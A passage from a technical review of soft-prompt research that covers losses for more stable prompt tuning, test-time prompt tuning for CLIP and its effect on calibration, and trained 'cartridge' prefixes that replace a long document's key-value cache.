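*Concentrate Attention* (2024) begins with how prompts perform on changed inputs, rather than how results vary between repeated runs. Its pilot experiment used RoBERTa-large to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. The researchers prepared six prompts on either product reviews or film reviews, then tested all six on another set of film reviews. Two were soft prompts, two contained worked examples, and two were strings of words found by a search program. Accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average, with losses ranging from 2.6 to 18.6.

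They then measured how much attention the model paid to each prompt at the position where it produces its answer. This is the prompt's share $\lambda$ from the attention formula, within one layer. If $c_i$ is this share for the $i$-th of $M$ inputs, its strength $S$ and fluctuation $F$ are

$$S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i, \qquad F = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(c_i - S)^2}$$

The prompt that transferred best had the highest strength in the last layers, above 0.8 in one of them, and the lowest fluctuation. Between two prompts of similar strength, the one with lower fluctuation transferred better. Six prompts of three different kinds are limited evidence for a general rule, and a prompt with worked examples differs from a soft prompt in many ways besides attention.

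The researchers turned the pattern into a loss with three weighted parts:

$$w_1\,\text{loss}_{\text{task}} + w_2\,(1-S) + w_3\,\text{loss}_{\text{pattern}}$$

The second part rewards strong attention on the prompt. The third uses a contrastive loss like StablePT's to make the list of attention weights on the individual prompt vectors similar for inputs with the same label.

The third part does not quite match the diagnosis. It compares lists of attention weights by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size. Weights of 0.1 and 0.1 on two prompt vectors count as identical to weights of 0.4 and 0.4, even though the prompt's total share of attention has risen from 0.2 to 0.8. The loss therefore steadies how attention divides among the prompt vectors, but not directly the prompt's total share. Raising that share also leaves less attention for the input, so the task loss has to keep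 it from growing too large.

In the main test, training used 32 examples from each of two sources, and testing used a third source. SST-2 and MR contain film reviews, and CR contains product reviews. The table gives accuracy and standard deviation over ten seeds.

| Training sources | Test source | Prompt tuning | With the new loss | Prefix tuning | With the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, MR | CR | 64.7 ± 3.8 | 66.2 ± 3.7 | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 68.3 ± 3.0 |
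| CR, MR | SST-2 | 65.5 ± 2.7 | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 83.3 ± 0.4 | 85.1 ± 0.4 |
| SST-2, CR | MR | 65.1 ± 3.9 | 65.9 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 0.9 | 77.5 ± 0.4 |

Accuracy rose in every case. Prefix tuning showed the clearest gains, about two points each on SST-2 and MR, with little variation between runs. But for both tests, the training data already included film reviews from another collection. Only the first row covers a subject missing from the training data, and its gains of 1.5 and 2.4 points are small compared with the variation between seeds.

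In the same kind of test on three sets of inference questions, the new loss also raised scores, but every soft prompt scored between 41% and 54%. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so the gains are weak evidence that the loss helps.

Written prompts often transferred better than soft prompts. With a few labelled examples in its input and no training, the model scored 84.3% on the unseen product reviews, 16 points above the best soft prompt. It also did better than the soft prompts on MR, but not on SST-2.

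With the new loss, accuracy also varied less with the choice of starting values. On the unseen SST-2 reviews, the standard deviation across five kinds of starting values fell from 2.25 points to 1.14, and the lowest of the five accuracies rose to 66.9%. Accuracy improved for all five kinds, but the smaller spread could be due to chance because each standard deviation comes from only five values. Across repeated runs with one kind of starting values and different seeds, the standard deviation on the same test fell only from 2.7 to 2.5.

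### The shape of a prompt

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, use "stable" in another sense. They treat the vectors of a prompt as a cloud of points and study its shape during training with persistent homology, a technique from topology. The technique joins every pair of points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. Separate clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. Persistent homology records the range of distances over which each cluster and loop lasts.

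When Huang and colleagues trained prompts on Gemma-2B-IT, loops became fewer and clusters lasted longer. The average lifetime of clusters had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy. They tracked the prompts' shape and accuracy over the course of training, so cluster lifetime and accuracy could rise together without one causing the other.

Their loss encourages the shape they saw in successful prompts. One part keeps the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbours about equal. The other penalises pairs whose distance $D_{ij}$ is below a lower limit $\delta$ or above an upper limit $\zeta$:

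$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[a\max(0,\delta-D_{ij})^2 + b\max(0,D_{ij}-\zeta)^2\Big]$$

This raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 14.2% to 20.5% on Gemma-2B-IT and from 72.0% to 77.2% on Qwen1.5-14B. The models also learned to answer their training examples correctly in fewer steps, 62 instead of 118 on Gemma. But the strongest competing method, DPC, scored within a percentage point on all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and scored higher on one. Each test set had 100 questions, so most of the differences between the two methods amount to less than one question.

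Huang and colleagues do not report how much their results vary across random seeds, or any tests on shifted inputs. A prompt whose points settle into a regular shape could still produce different answers after retraining.

### Tests, models and baselines

The experiments differ in what they measured:

| Method | Repeated runs | Shifted inputs | Models | Main baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 5 seeds | None | BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, ALBERT-xxlarge | P-tuning, P-Tuning v2, data augmentation |
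| Ten-number training | 10 runs | None, but new tasks | BART-base | Prompt tuning, full fine-tuning |
| StablePT | 10 seeds | None | RoBERTa, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B | Ten methods, including PPT and SPoT |
| Attention loss | 10 seeds | New review and question sources | RoBERTa-large, GPT-2 small, three 7B models | The same methods without the loss, written prompts |
| Topological loss | None reported | None | Five models, 2 to 14 billion weights | Prefix tuning, DPC, simpler penalties |

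Most of the evidence on spread in results comes from models with fewer than 400 million parameters. On the larger Llama 2 7B, StablePT's standard deviation averaged 0.5 over four tasks, compared with 1.9 for prompt tuning. The attention loss raised prefix tuning's accuracy on three 7B models by 1.6 to 2.1 points, measured on multiple-choice questions from datasets not used in training.

None of the main comparisons includes LoRA, which a user who wants steady results from a frozen model would probably consider first. In the Qwen3-VL study, LoRA's results varied much less than the soft prompt's.

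The prompt-tuning baselines may also have been weaker than necessary because their learning rates were low. Li and colleagues say in their survey that prompt tuning depends heavily on the learning rate. StablePT's experiments used a rate of 0.0001 for about 800 steps. With AdamW, the optimiser used, each step changes a value by roughly the learning rate at most, so the whole run could shift a prompt value by only about 0.08. The attention experiments used a rate of 0.00002 for prompt tuning over about 600 steps, which allows a shift of about 0.012. By comparison, Janusko and colleagues trained their judges at a rate of 0.03.

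Prompts that barely change during training stay close to their random starting values, which could make their results both poor and variable. This is only a suspicion, because models need different learning rates. A poorly chosen learning rate also doesn't explain all the instability, because Qin and colleagues searched over learning rates for their baseline and still found that prompt tuning varied more than full fine-tuning.

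### Steadier runs and accuracy on new inputs

A training method can give similar results across random seeds and still produce prompts that do much worse on new kinds of input. In the attention experiments, ordinary prompt tuning averaged 75.9% on product reviews when it was trained on them, but 64.7% when it was trained on film reviews. Removing all variation between seeds around these averages would leave the gap of about 11 points unchanged.

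Some methods could make the same weakness appear more consistently across runs. If ten-number training or a written prompt steers every run towards the same solution, and that solution relies on words found only in film reviews, all the runs will fail on product reviews.

The attention experiments also show that a method's spread on familiar data can be a poor guide to its spread on other data. When trained and tested on product reviews, prefix tuning had a standard deviation of 0.8 and P-Tuning v2 had 1.5. When trained on film reviews and tested on the same product reviews, prefix tuning had the larger standard deviation, 3.2 compared with 1.6, though both averaged 65.9% accuracy.

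A training method can also improve accuracy on unfamiliar inputs while making results on familiar inputs less stable. Adding the attention loss to prefix tuning raised accuracy on all three unseen review sources. On familiar reviews, the standard deviation increased slightly in all three tests, for example from 0.8 to 1.3 on product reviews.

Variation between runs can help a user who has labelled examples from the new source, because they can test the prompt from each run on those examples and try to pick the best. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.7 points when the standard deviation is 3.2 but only 0.8 points when it is 0.7. Without labelled examples, the user has no reliable way to identify the best run, and a single run is as likely to score below the average as above it.

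## Tuning the prompt on each test image

CoOp trains one prompt in advance and uses it for every image, including images unlike those in its training set. In *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) proposed tuning the prompt separately on each test image, without any labels. Their method makes CLIP more accurate on several kinds of shifted input. Later experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from using many crops of the image, and that the tuning makes CLIP overconfident.

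### One gradient step per picture

The method, TPT, starts from the embeddings of the four words "a photo of a", which contain 2,048 numbers. For each picture, it then takes six steps:

1. Make 63 randomly cropped and flipped copies and add the original, giving 64 views.
2. Classify every view with the starting prompt.
3. Keep the most confident tenth of the views, which is six.
4. Average the class probabilities of those six.
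5. Change the prompt by one gradient step that makes the average more confident.
6. Classify the original picture with the changed prompt, then restore the starting prompt.

Entropy measures confidence in steps 3 and 5. For probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ over $K$ classes, it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c$$

This is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when every class is equally likely. If $S$ is the set of $m$ kept views and $p_{ic}$ is the probability of class $c$ in view $i$, the loss in step 5 is

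$$L = H(\bar p), \qquad \bar p_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in S} p_{ic}$$

Step 3 is needed because a random crop may miss the object entirely. Restoring the prompt in step 6 is essential. When Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the updates build up from one image to the next in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and eventually to about 3%.

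Shu and colleagues compared TPT with written prompts and with prompts trained on 16 images per ImageNet class. They measured average accuracy on the four ImageNet variants and on ten datasets with other classes.

| Prompt | Labelled pictures | ImageNet variants | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hand-written phrase | None | 57.2 | 63.6 |
| Average over 80 phrases | None | 59.4 | 64.6 |
| CoOp | 16 per class | 59.3 | 63.9 |
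| CoCoOp | 16 per class | 59.9 | 64.6 |
| TPT | None | 60.8 | 65.1 |
| TPT starting from CoOp's prompt | 16 per class | 62.8 | – |

TPT has the highest averages of the methods that use no labels, but its lead over the 80 phrases on the ImageNet variants comes mostly from ImageNet-A, where it scored 54.8% and the phrases scored 49.9%. On sketches and artworks, the phrases scored slightly higher.

Results hardly vary between random seeds. In *USE*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) re-ran TPT with two image encoders and found a standard deviation of at most 0.48 points on any of 15 datasets. Every run starts from the same words and takes one small step, so the seed affects little besides the crops. The learning rate matters more. Results differed by 5.3 points between the best and worst rates that Huang and colleagues tried.

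### A step in the wrong direction

The loss doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a step can make the model more confident in a wrong one. Suppose an image shows a cat, the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and TPT keeps the two most confident of three views. Suppose also that the step raises the "dog" score by 0.5 relative to the "cat" score in every view.

| View | Probability of "dog" | Entropy | Kept | "Dog" after the step |
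|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.45 | 0.69 | No | 0.57 |
| First crop | 0.90 | 0.33 | Yes | 0.94 |
| Second crop | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.87 |

The average probability of "dog" over the kept views rises from 0.85 to 0.90, and the entropy of the averaged distribution falls from 0.42 to 0.32, as the step intends. But CLIP's answer for the whole picture has changed from "cat" to "dog".

With two classes, raising the average probability of the leading class always lowers the entropy. If that probability is $p$, the slope of the entropy is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is negative because $p$ is above one half.

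In an example from *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), CLIP correctly labelled a flower a petunia with 40% confidence. After TPT's tuning step, it labelled the same flower garden phlox with 91% confidence.

### What each stage contributes

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (*What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, 2026) measured each stage's effect on ImageNet-A accuracy by computing the views once, then varying one stage while holding the others fixed. Choosing views by entropy accounted for 18.94 percentage points and averaging them for 2.13. The prompt update lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, a difference that a statistical test could not distinguish from zero.

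Choosing views by entropy adds 18.94 points, more than TPT's gain over CLIP on this dataset, which is about 7 points. Accuracy with entropy selection was 59.6% in the audit's main comparison, which implies just over 40% without it. Plain CLIP scores 47.9% on the uncropped pictures. Crops can cover as little as 8% of a picture, so using them indiscriminately lowers accuracy, and much of the 18.94 points comes from avoiding this harm.

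The formula for the gradient suggests why the update does so little. If $z_{jc}$ is the score that view $j$ gives class $c$ before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{jc}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c'} p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}\log\frac{\bar p_c}{\bar p_{c'}}$$

The product $p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}$ is small when a view puts nearly all its probability on one class. With two classes, it is 0.25 when they are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has 99% of the probability. The filter therefore keeps the views that contribute least to the prompt's update.

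TPT also takes a step of about the same size whether the leading class is far ahead or almost tied. It resets its optimiser, AdamW, for every picture, and AdamW's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient entry, so each of the prompt's 2,048 numbers moves by about 0.005. Sukumar and Thayasiyam offer this as an explanation of the measurement, not as proof that the update must be useless.

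### Errors that a better choice of views could fix

In the audit, an error is reducible if the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one of the 64 views gives the right class. Between 49% and 73% of errors were reducible. To measure how much accuracy could be gained, Sukumar and Thayasiyam used the true labels to pick the same number of views. This raised accuracy by 12.4 to 26.8 points, depending on the dataset and image encoder.

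They then tested whether entropy ranks correct views ahead of incorrect ones. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct view has lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect view of the same picture. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Entropy scored 0.788 over all pictures but only 0.503 on reducible errors. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the figures were 0.738 and 0.501.

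Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested whether the low score on reducible errors was an artefact of how the pictures were selected. Confident views dominate the average, so selecting pictures with a wrong average might favour those whose confident views happen to be wrong. As a control, they randomly split each picture's views in half, using one half to decide whether the picture was a reducible error and the other to measure the ranking. If the selection had caused the low score, this should have raised it, but the score was 0.503 with the control and 0.504 without it.

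Selecting by entropy is still slightly better than selecting at random. On reducible errors, again with split halves, random selection gave 17.2% accuracy, entropy 20.2% and selection with the true labels 84.0%. Entropy therefore gave about 4.5% of the possible improvement over random selection.

Part of the reason is that entropy ignores which class has which probability. A view with 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog" has the same entropy as one with the figures reversed. To measure the effect of losing this information, Sukumar and Thayasiyam trained two predictors of a view's reliability on the same probabilities, sorted by size for the first and by class for the second. Choosing views with the second predictor gave accuracy 8.6 points higher on average, and higher in all 40 combinations of dataset and encoder. Both predictors needed true labels for training, so the result shows that the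 probabilities contain useful information but not how to extract it without labels.

### Ranking crops by size

The program that makes the crops already knows how much of the picture each one covers. Sukumar and Thayasiyam ranked the views by this area as well as by entropy, and combined the two ranks:

$$(1-\omega)\,r^{\text{entropy}} + \omega\, r^{\text{area}}$$

On 15 datasets, the combined rule raised average accuracy from 63.2% to 64.2%. It did better than entropy alone on 14 of them, and seven of those gains were statistically significant. On the texture dataset, accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

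The comparison gives the new rule some advantage, because Sukumar and Thayasiyam fitted both $\omega$ and the number of views to keep on four fifths of each dataset, for use on the remaining fifth, while the entropy rule kept its published settings. They also describe a "label-free" measurement that predicts which datasets will benefit, but it requires labels to determine which views are correct. A user with only unlabelled images could neither fit the settings nor make the measurement.

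The reason for the gain is unknown, since tests contradicted both explanations written down in advance. Crop size also adds little to a better confidence score. Replacing ordinary entropy with a variant called Tsallis entropy gave 63.6% by itself, and in eight tests under a stricter procedure, combining Tsallis entropy with crop size never beat the better of the two alone.

The audit sampled 2,000 pictures per dataset, did not run the published code of TPT or its successors, and excluded methods that learn from a batch or stream of pictures. Its most important limit is that it scored the averaged prediction, whereas TPT takes its final answer from the original picture. Without the update, that answer would be the same as plain CLIP's, so all of TPT's own gain must come from the update.

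### When the update helps

Jiang and colleagues provide the comparison needed to reconcile these results. They tested every combination of three ways of treating the prompt and three ways of giving the final answer. The table shows accuracy averaged separately over ImageNet with its variants and over the ten other datasets.

| Final answer from | No update | TPT's update | USE's update |
|---|---|---|---|
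| The original picture | 61.4 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| An equal average of the kept views | 64.2 | 64.1 | 64.6 |
| USE's weighted average | 64.3 | 64.4 | 64.8 |

TPT's prompt update raises accuracy by 2.2 points when the answer comes from the original image, because the crops can then affect the answer only through the update. Averaging the views without updating the prompt raises accuracy by 2.8 points. When the answer already uses that average, adding TPT's update lowers accuracy by 0.06 points, which agrees with the audit.

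USE changes both the average and the update. It gives the original picture a weight $\beta$ of 0.3 to 0.7, which is higher when the original has lower entropy than most of the crops. The other kept views share the rest. If $p^{\text{orig}}$ and $p^{\text{crops}}$ are the two sets of probabilities, the combined prediction is

$$q = \beta\,p^{\text{orig}} + (1-\beta)\,p^{\text{crops}}$$

The update then treats $q$ as a provisional label and moves the views' average prediction towards the classes $q$ favours. USE skips the update when all the kept views agree, which happens for over 60% of images.

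The last row of the table shows the effect of this update separately from the choice of views. The update adds about 0.4 points (64.3 to 64.8, both rounded). The gain is small, but it appears in both groups of datasets and is larger than the usual variation between seeds. On the ten other datasets, full USE took 0.144 seconds and 6.6 gigabytes of memory per image, compared with 0.059 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes for the weighted average alone.

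*Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning* reports larger gains, but its experiments do not separate the effect of updating the prompt from the effects of the method's other parts. Its method, D²TPT, stores confident predictions from earlier images and uses them to correct later ones. It also gives more weight to views that resemble the others, and tunes shifts to both the image and text vectors. D²TPT scored 65.3% on the ImageNet variants and 68.9% on the ten other datasets, compared with 60.8% and 65.1% for TPT.

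When Song and colleagues removed the stored predictions, the weighting and another loss that aligns images with text, the method still scored 64.6% and 67.1%. Most of its lead on the ImageNet variants therefore came from the remaining parts, which included class descriptions written by GPT-4. None of their tests removed only the update.

Other researchers had already questioned the need for tuning. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) introduced MTA, which combines the views' image vectors without changing the prompt, and reported that it was more accurate than TPT and much faster. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, MTA beat TPT by 0.7 points on ImageNet and its variants but only matched it on the ten other datasets.

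More updating can still help TPT itself. Huang and colleagues raised its accuracy from 52.0% with one update step to 56.1% with 20, which took about 15 times as much computing time. Shu and colleagues had seen no significant gain beyond two steps. Using more views with a single step added 3.8 points in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

The benefit of TPT also depends on the kind of shift. On pictures damaged by noise, blur and similar faults, Huang and colleagues found almost no benefit, with TPT scoring 25.6% against 25.5% for plain CLIP. On the ten datasets with other classes, the best methods gathered information from earlier test pictures. One of them, OnZeta, averaged 69.4%, compared with 65.0% for TPT. TPT uses only crops of the current picture, and crops of one flower contain no information about the other flowers in the dataset.

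### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If group $b$ has $n_b$ predictions,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

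Lowering entropy damages calibration because it can raise confidence without improving any answer. In the cat example, doubling the gap between the two scores would raise the average for "dog" from 0.85 to about 0.96, but the answer would still be wrong. *D-TPT* (Han and Hwang, 2025) describes the same effect in CLIP's vectors. TPT's step moves the leading class's text vector towards the image vector and pushes the others away, which widens the range of scores.

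Their remedy addresses an imbalance within CLIP's text vectors, where a single entry is much larger than the rest for every class and strongly affects predictions. D-TPT applies a softmax to the $D$ entries of each class's text vector, giving positive numbers $s_{c1},\dots,s_{cD}$ that add up to one. It then adds a penalty to TPT's loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{d=1}^{D} s_{cd}\log(D\,s_{cd})$$

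The penalty is zero when all the entries are equal and grows as a few come to dominate. Of two earlier methods, C-TPT instead spreads the classes' text vectors away from their centre, and O-TPT pushes them towards right angles with one another. The second pair of columns covers ImageNet and the ten other datasets.

| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet variants | ECE | Accuracy, 11 datasets | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
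| Hand-written prompt | 57.2 | 4.9 | 63.8 | 4.3 |
| TPT | 60.2 | 11.8 | 65.1 | 11.4 |
| C-TPT | 58.3 | 5.4 | 64.5 | 5.0 |
| O-TPT | 58.5 | 5.1 | 64.0 | 4.8 |
| D-TPT | 57.9 | 3.8 | 64.7 | 4.2 |

TPT more than doubles the calibration error in both groups. D-TPT lowers it to slightly below the hand-written prompt's error, but on the ImageNet variants it keeps only 0.7 of TPT's 3.1-point gain in accuracy. The trade-off is better with a ResNet-50 encoder, where D-TPT keeps 2.3 of 2.7 points and reduces the error from 17.1 to 8.1. TPT harms calibration more when it starts from a CoOp prompt. On the 11 datasets, it then raises the error from 5.2 to 18.6, and D-TPT reduces it only to 7.0.

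Han and Hwang also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. TPT hardly changed this separation on the 11 datasets and slightly improved it on the ImageNet variants, so the problem seems to be mainly how high the confidence is. Rescaling the scores after the update could fix that without reducing accuracy.

*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) takes this approach. If tuning lowers the entropy for a picture, the method divides all the class scores by the smallest number that restores the entropy of the untuned prediction. Dividing every score by the same number cannot change which class comes first. For the petunia, this would raise the entropy from 0.50 back to CLIP's original 1.47 and lower the 91% confidence, but the answer would still be garden phlox.

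## Cartridges: long trained prefixes and questions they were not trained on

Test-time tuning adjusts a prompt after the input arrives. A prefix that replaces a long document cannot work this way, because its training must finish before users ask questions. The document stays the same, so the distribution shift comes from the questions.

### Storing a document as keys and values

When a language model reads a document, it stores the keys and values of every token so that later tokens can attend to them. This store, called the KV cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes 84 gigabytes.

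*Cartridges* replaces this store with a much shorter one, called a cartridge, which is trained by prefix tuning. A cartridge is still much longer than most trained prefixes, with between 128 and 8,192 positions in the paper's main experiments. The operator loads it in place of the document's cache and puts the user's question after it. Ideally, the model then answers any question as well as it would with the document in its context.

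### A prefix that mostly recites

The simplest way to train a cartridge is to have the model predict the document's own text, one token after another. The researchers tried this on chip company AMD's 2022 annual report, which is almost 100,000 tokens long. They tested the cartridge on eight kinds of question about the report, which another language model wrote. Some asked for a single fact, and others required arithmetic, counting, comparing distant sections or writing a poem. The researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives the reference answer a high probability.

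The cartridge memorised the report almost perfectly and used 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it did poorly on questions that required anything other than recitation. The training loss measured only how well the model continued the report, so it could not have revealed this problem.

This result also limits one 2021 argument for soft prompts, that they are too small to memorise their training data. A long prefix can memorise a whole document and still help little in answering questions about it.

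### Questions the model asks itself

The remedy, called self-study, trains the cartridge on conversations about the document instead of on its text. The model produces these conversations itself:

1. A program picks a passage, usually between 512 and 4,096 tokens long.
2. It randomly picks one of five kinds of seed prompt. These ask for a request to restructure information, a request for a summary, a factual question, a question about a practical use or a creative question.
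3. With the passage and the seed prompt in view, the model writes a user's message.
4. A second copy of the model answers the message with only the passage in view.

The seed prompts never mention the document's subject, so the same five kinds work for medical records and grammar books.

Training then makes the model with the cartridge imitate the model with the passage in view. Let $x$ be a conversation, $c$ the passage behind it and $Z$ the cartridge. If $p(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i})$ is the model's distribution over the next token with the passage in view, and $p_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})$ is its distribution with the cartridge instead, the loss is

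$$\text{loss}(Z) = \sum_{(x,c)}\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i})\,\big\|\,p_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the measure of difference that ProGrad uses to compare two prompts' predictions, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. This loss uses more information than ordinary next-token training, which uses only the word that appeared in the conversation. If the model with the passage in its context gives "March" a probability of 0.7 and "early" a probability of 0.3, this loss uses both probabilities.

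The researchers tested the varied seed prompts and the loss separately. One test was to translate from Kalamang, a language with little written material, using a grammar book. The score for this test, chrF, measures how much the short character sequences in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation. LongHealth contains multiple-choice questions about patient records, and QASPER contains questions about research papers.

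| Change | Translation (chrF) | LongHealth (accuracy) | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one general seed prompt to five kinds | 24.1 to 32.0 | 43.6% to 48.4% | No clear gain |
| From next-token loss to the loss above, same conversations | 24.9 to 33.5 | 47.6% to 51.3% | Some gain |

The appendix gives slightly different figures for some of these comparisons. For the varied seed prompts on LongHealth, it reports a rise from 45.8% to 51.3%, a gain of 5.5 points instead of 4.8.

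Varied seed prompts helped where the test questions differed most from simple requests for facts. The researchers suggest that QASPER did not benefit because its questions need less reasoning. On the choice of training loss, they note that longer next-token training might close the gap, since scores were still rising when training stopped.

With the full method, cartridges matched the quality of reading the document while using 38.6 times less memory on average. The method also worked on a textbook of 484,000 tokens, though the Llama model could read only 128,000 at once, because self-study needs only one passage at a time. However, training takes a lot of compute. Training a good cartridge for an 8-billion-weight model took about half an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

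### Facts that the training questions miss

A cartridge can still fail on facts that the synthetic conversations rarely mention. *Cartridges at Scale* found this problem in company earnings reports, where the original method produced questions about the commentary and neglected the figures in the tables. The researchers then had a larger model write the questions, 20 at a time, with instructions to cover different facts. Accuracy on FinQA, a set of calculations from such reports, rose from 55.9% to 62.7%. It reached 64.7% when they also sampled longer documents more often, close to the 66.8% that the model scored with the report in its context. Because they introduced the larger model and the batches together, the experiment does not show which mattered more.

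Cartridge size also matters more for some questions than for others. Across 380 earnings reports, accuracy fell from 62.7% with cartridges half the length of the document to 23.0% with cartridges about a hundredth of its length. On questions about technical support notes, the same reduction lowered the score only from 75.8% to 74.7%. Tables of exact figures, like those in earnings reports, are evidently harder to compress.

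Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, repeated the original method on Llama 3.1 8B and checked individual answers. Each cartridge started as the cache of the first part of a patient record. This untrained start scored 48.7% on LongHealth, compared with 41.5% with no record, and training raised the score to 59.2%. Of 1,000 answers, training corrected 195 but made 90 correct ones wrong, which the average score doesn't show.

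### Starting values and the first token

Li and Liang had found directly trained prefixes unstable, and in their method a small network generated the prefix during training. The *Cartridges* researchers found that good starting values made this network unnecessary. They compared three kinds of start on LongHealth, where guessing would score 20%:

| Starting values | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | 29.9% |
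| Keys and values from unrelated text | 51.3% |
| Keys and values from the document's opening | 55.3% |

Most of the gain comes from starting with keys and values that the model computed from real text, even though the text was a Wikipedia article on gradients. Starting with the document itself instead adds another four points.

Diaz (2025), in *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, saved cartridges at intervals during training and measured how far their key and value vectors had turned. The values often turned ten times as far as the keys. The keys determine which queries attend to a position, so training seems to leave this matching mostly unchanged and store the document's content in the values. A cartridge that starts from random vectors has no useful keys, so training has to find useful keys and values at the same time.

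Diaz trained cartridges on two collections, starting both from the same text, then replaced the medical cartridge's keys with the other's. With Llama 3.1 8B, the number of correct LongHealth answers fell only from 76 to 68 out of 200. But the model answered only 34 questions correctly both times, so the swap changed far more than eight answers. Guessing would get about 40 right, which probably accounts for many of the changes. Diaz also trained these cartridges for much less time than the best ones in the original work.

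Diaz then tried starting the cartridge from 64-token chunks from random places in the document instead of from its opening. Over ten training runs on Llama 1B, training reached a target perplexity in significantly fewer steps. The test used one dataset and measured only speed, so it does not show that the finished cartridges vary less or answer new questions better. *Cartridges at Scale* reports a similar benefit from starting each cartridge from its own document instead of an arbitrary text, which lowered the initial loss by about 50% and the final loss by about 10%.

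Llama's input always begins with the same start-of-text marker, and attention heads put much of their weight on it, an effect known as an attention sink. In *Cartridges*, runs that trained this first position along with the rest were unstable, and in some of them accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, temporarily fell below 30%. *Cartridges* therefore keeps the first key and value fixed, as does *Cartridges at Scale*.

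Shepard's results show that the model depends heavily on the start marker. Removing an ordinary position from a set of eight cartridges changed nothing, but removing every start marker made the model choose the same option for all 160 questions.

There is less evidence on variation between training runs. Shepard trained with two seeds and found gains of 10.5 and 10.8 points over the untrained start. This is encouraging, but two runs are too few to measure a spread. *Cartridges at Scale* reports standard deviations over three runs, most of them below two points. These probably reflect randomness in generating answers, because the paper also reports them for the model without a cartridge, where there is no training to repeat.

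### Questions unrelated to the document

A user may also ask a question unrelated to the document. *Cartridges* used MMLU to test accuracy on such questions, comparing prefixes with LoRA adapters of about the same size in memory. Accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 54.3% as the prefix grew from 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes, but it fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the LoRA adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes.

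Freezing a model might protect it because few values are trained or because its layers stay unchanged. The small number of trained values cannot be the reason here, since a 0.96-gigabyte prefix holds about 480 million numbers at 16-bit precision, yet did hardly more damage than one a sixth of its size. The comparison with LoRA, which changes what the layers compute, favours the explanation that leaving the layers unchanged preserves general knowledge.

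However, the result does not show that a prefix is harmless. The appendix gives LoRA's starting accuracy as 60.0%, not 54.7%. Whether 60.0% belongs to the smallest LoRA or to the untuned model, it is about five points higher than the accuracy with even the smallest prefix. If the appendix figure is correct, adding a prefix lowers accuracy, but making the prefix longer lowers it only a little more. The largest LoRA also had a rank of 1,632, while typical LoRA experiments use ranks below 100.

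The prefix also did better on questions about the document. Its best accuracy on LongHealth was 55.6%, compared with 47.3% for LoRA, whose accuracy fell to 41.3% at 0.96 gigabytes. Both methods were trained on synthetic conversations but tested on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers suggest that this change of format may have hurt LoRA more.

They say that the cause of the prefix's advantage is unclear. Diaz's measurements suggest one possible explanation. If a cartridge's keys still resemble those of ordinary text, queries from an unrelated question may match them poorly. The prefix may then receive only a small share of attention, as an irrelevant document would, even when it is long. Nobody has measured that share for cartridges.

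### Several cartridges at once

A model can also load cartridges together that were trained separately. *Cartridges* joined pairs trained on different company reports and found that the model could answer questions about both. This did not hold for a larger set in *Cartridges at Scale*, which trained a separate cartridge for each of 20 patients. The model scored 73.6% when it loaded only the relevant patient's cartridge, 26.0% when it loaded all 20, and 37.5% when it loaded none.

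Loading other patients' cartridges alongside the right one in a quarter of the training examples raised accuracy with all 20 loaded to 77.8%. Accuracy with only the right one loaded also rose, to 79.0%.

Shepard traced part of the problem to repeated start-of-text markers. Each cartridge has its own marker, while a normal input has only one in total. Joining eight cartridges lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, and removing the seven extra markers recovered 13.8 of those points. Shepard also based 30% of each cartridge's training conversations on other patients' records, which did not help. Training beside other cartridges may therefore matter more than training on other documents, although the two studies used different models and settings.

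### Longer documents than in training

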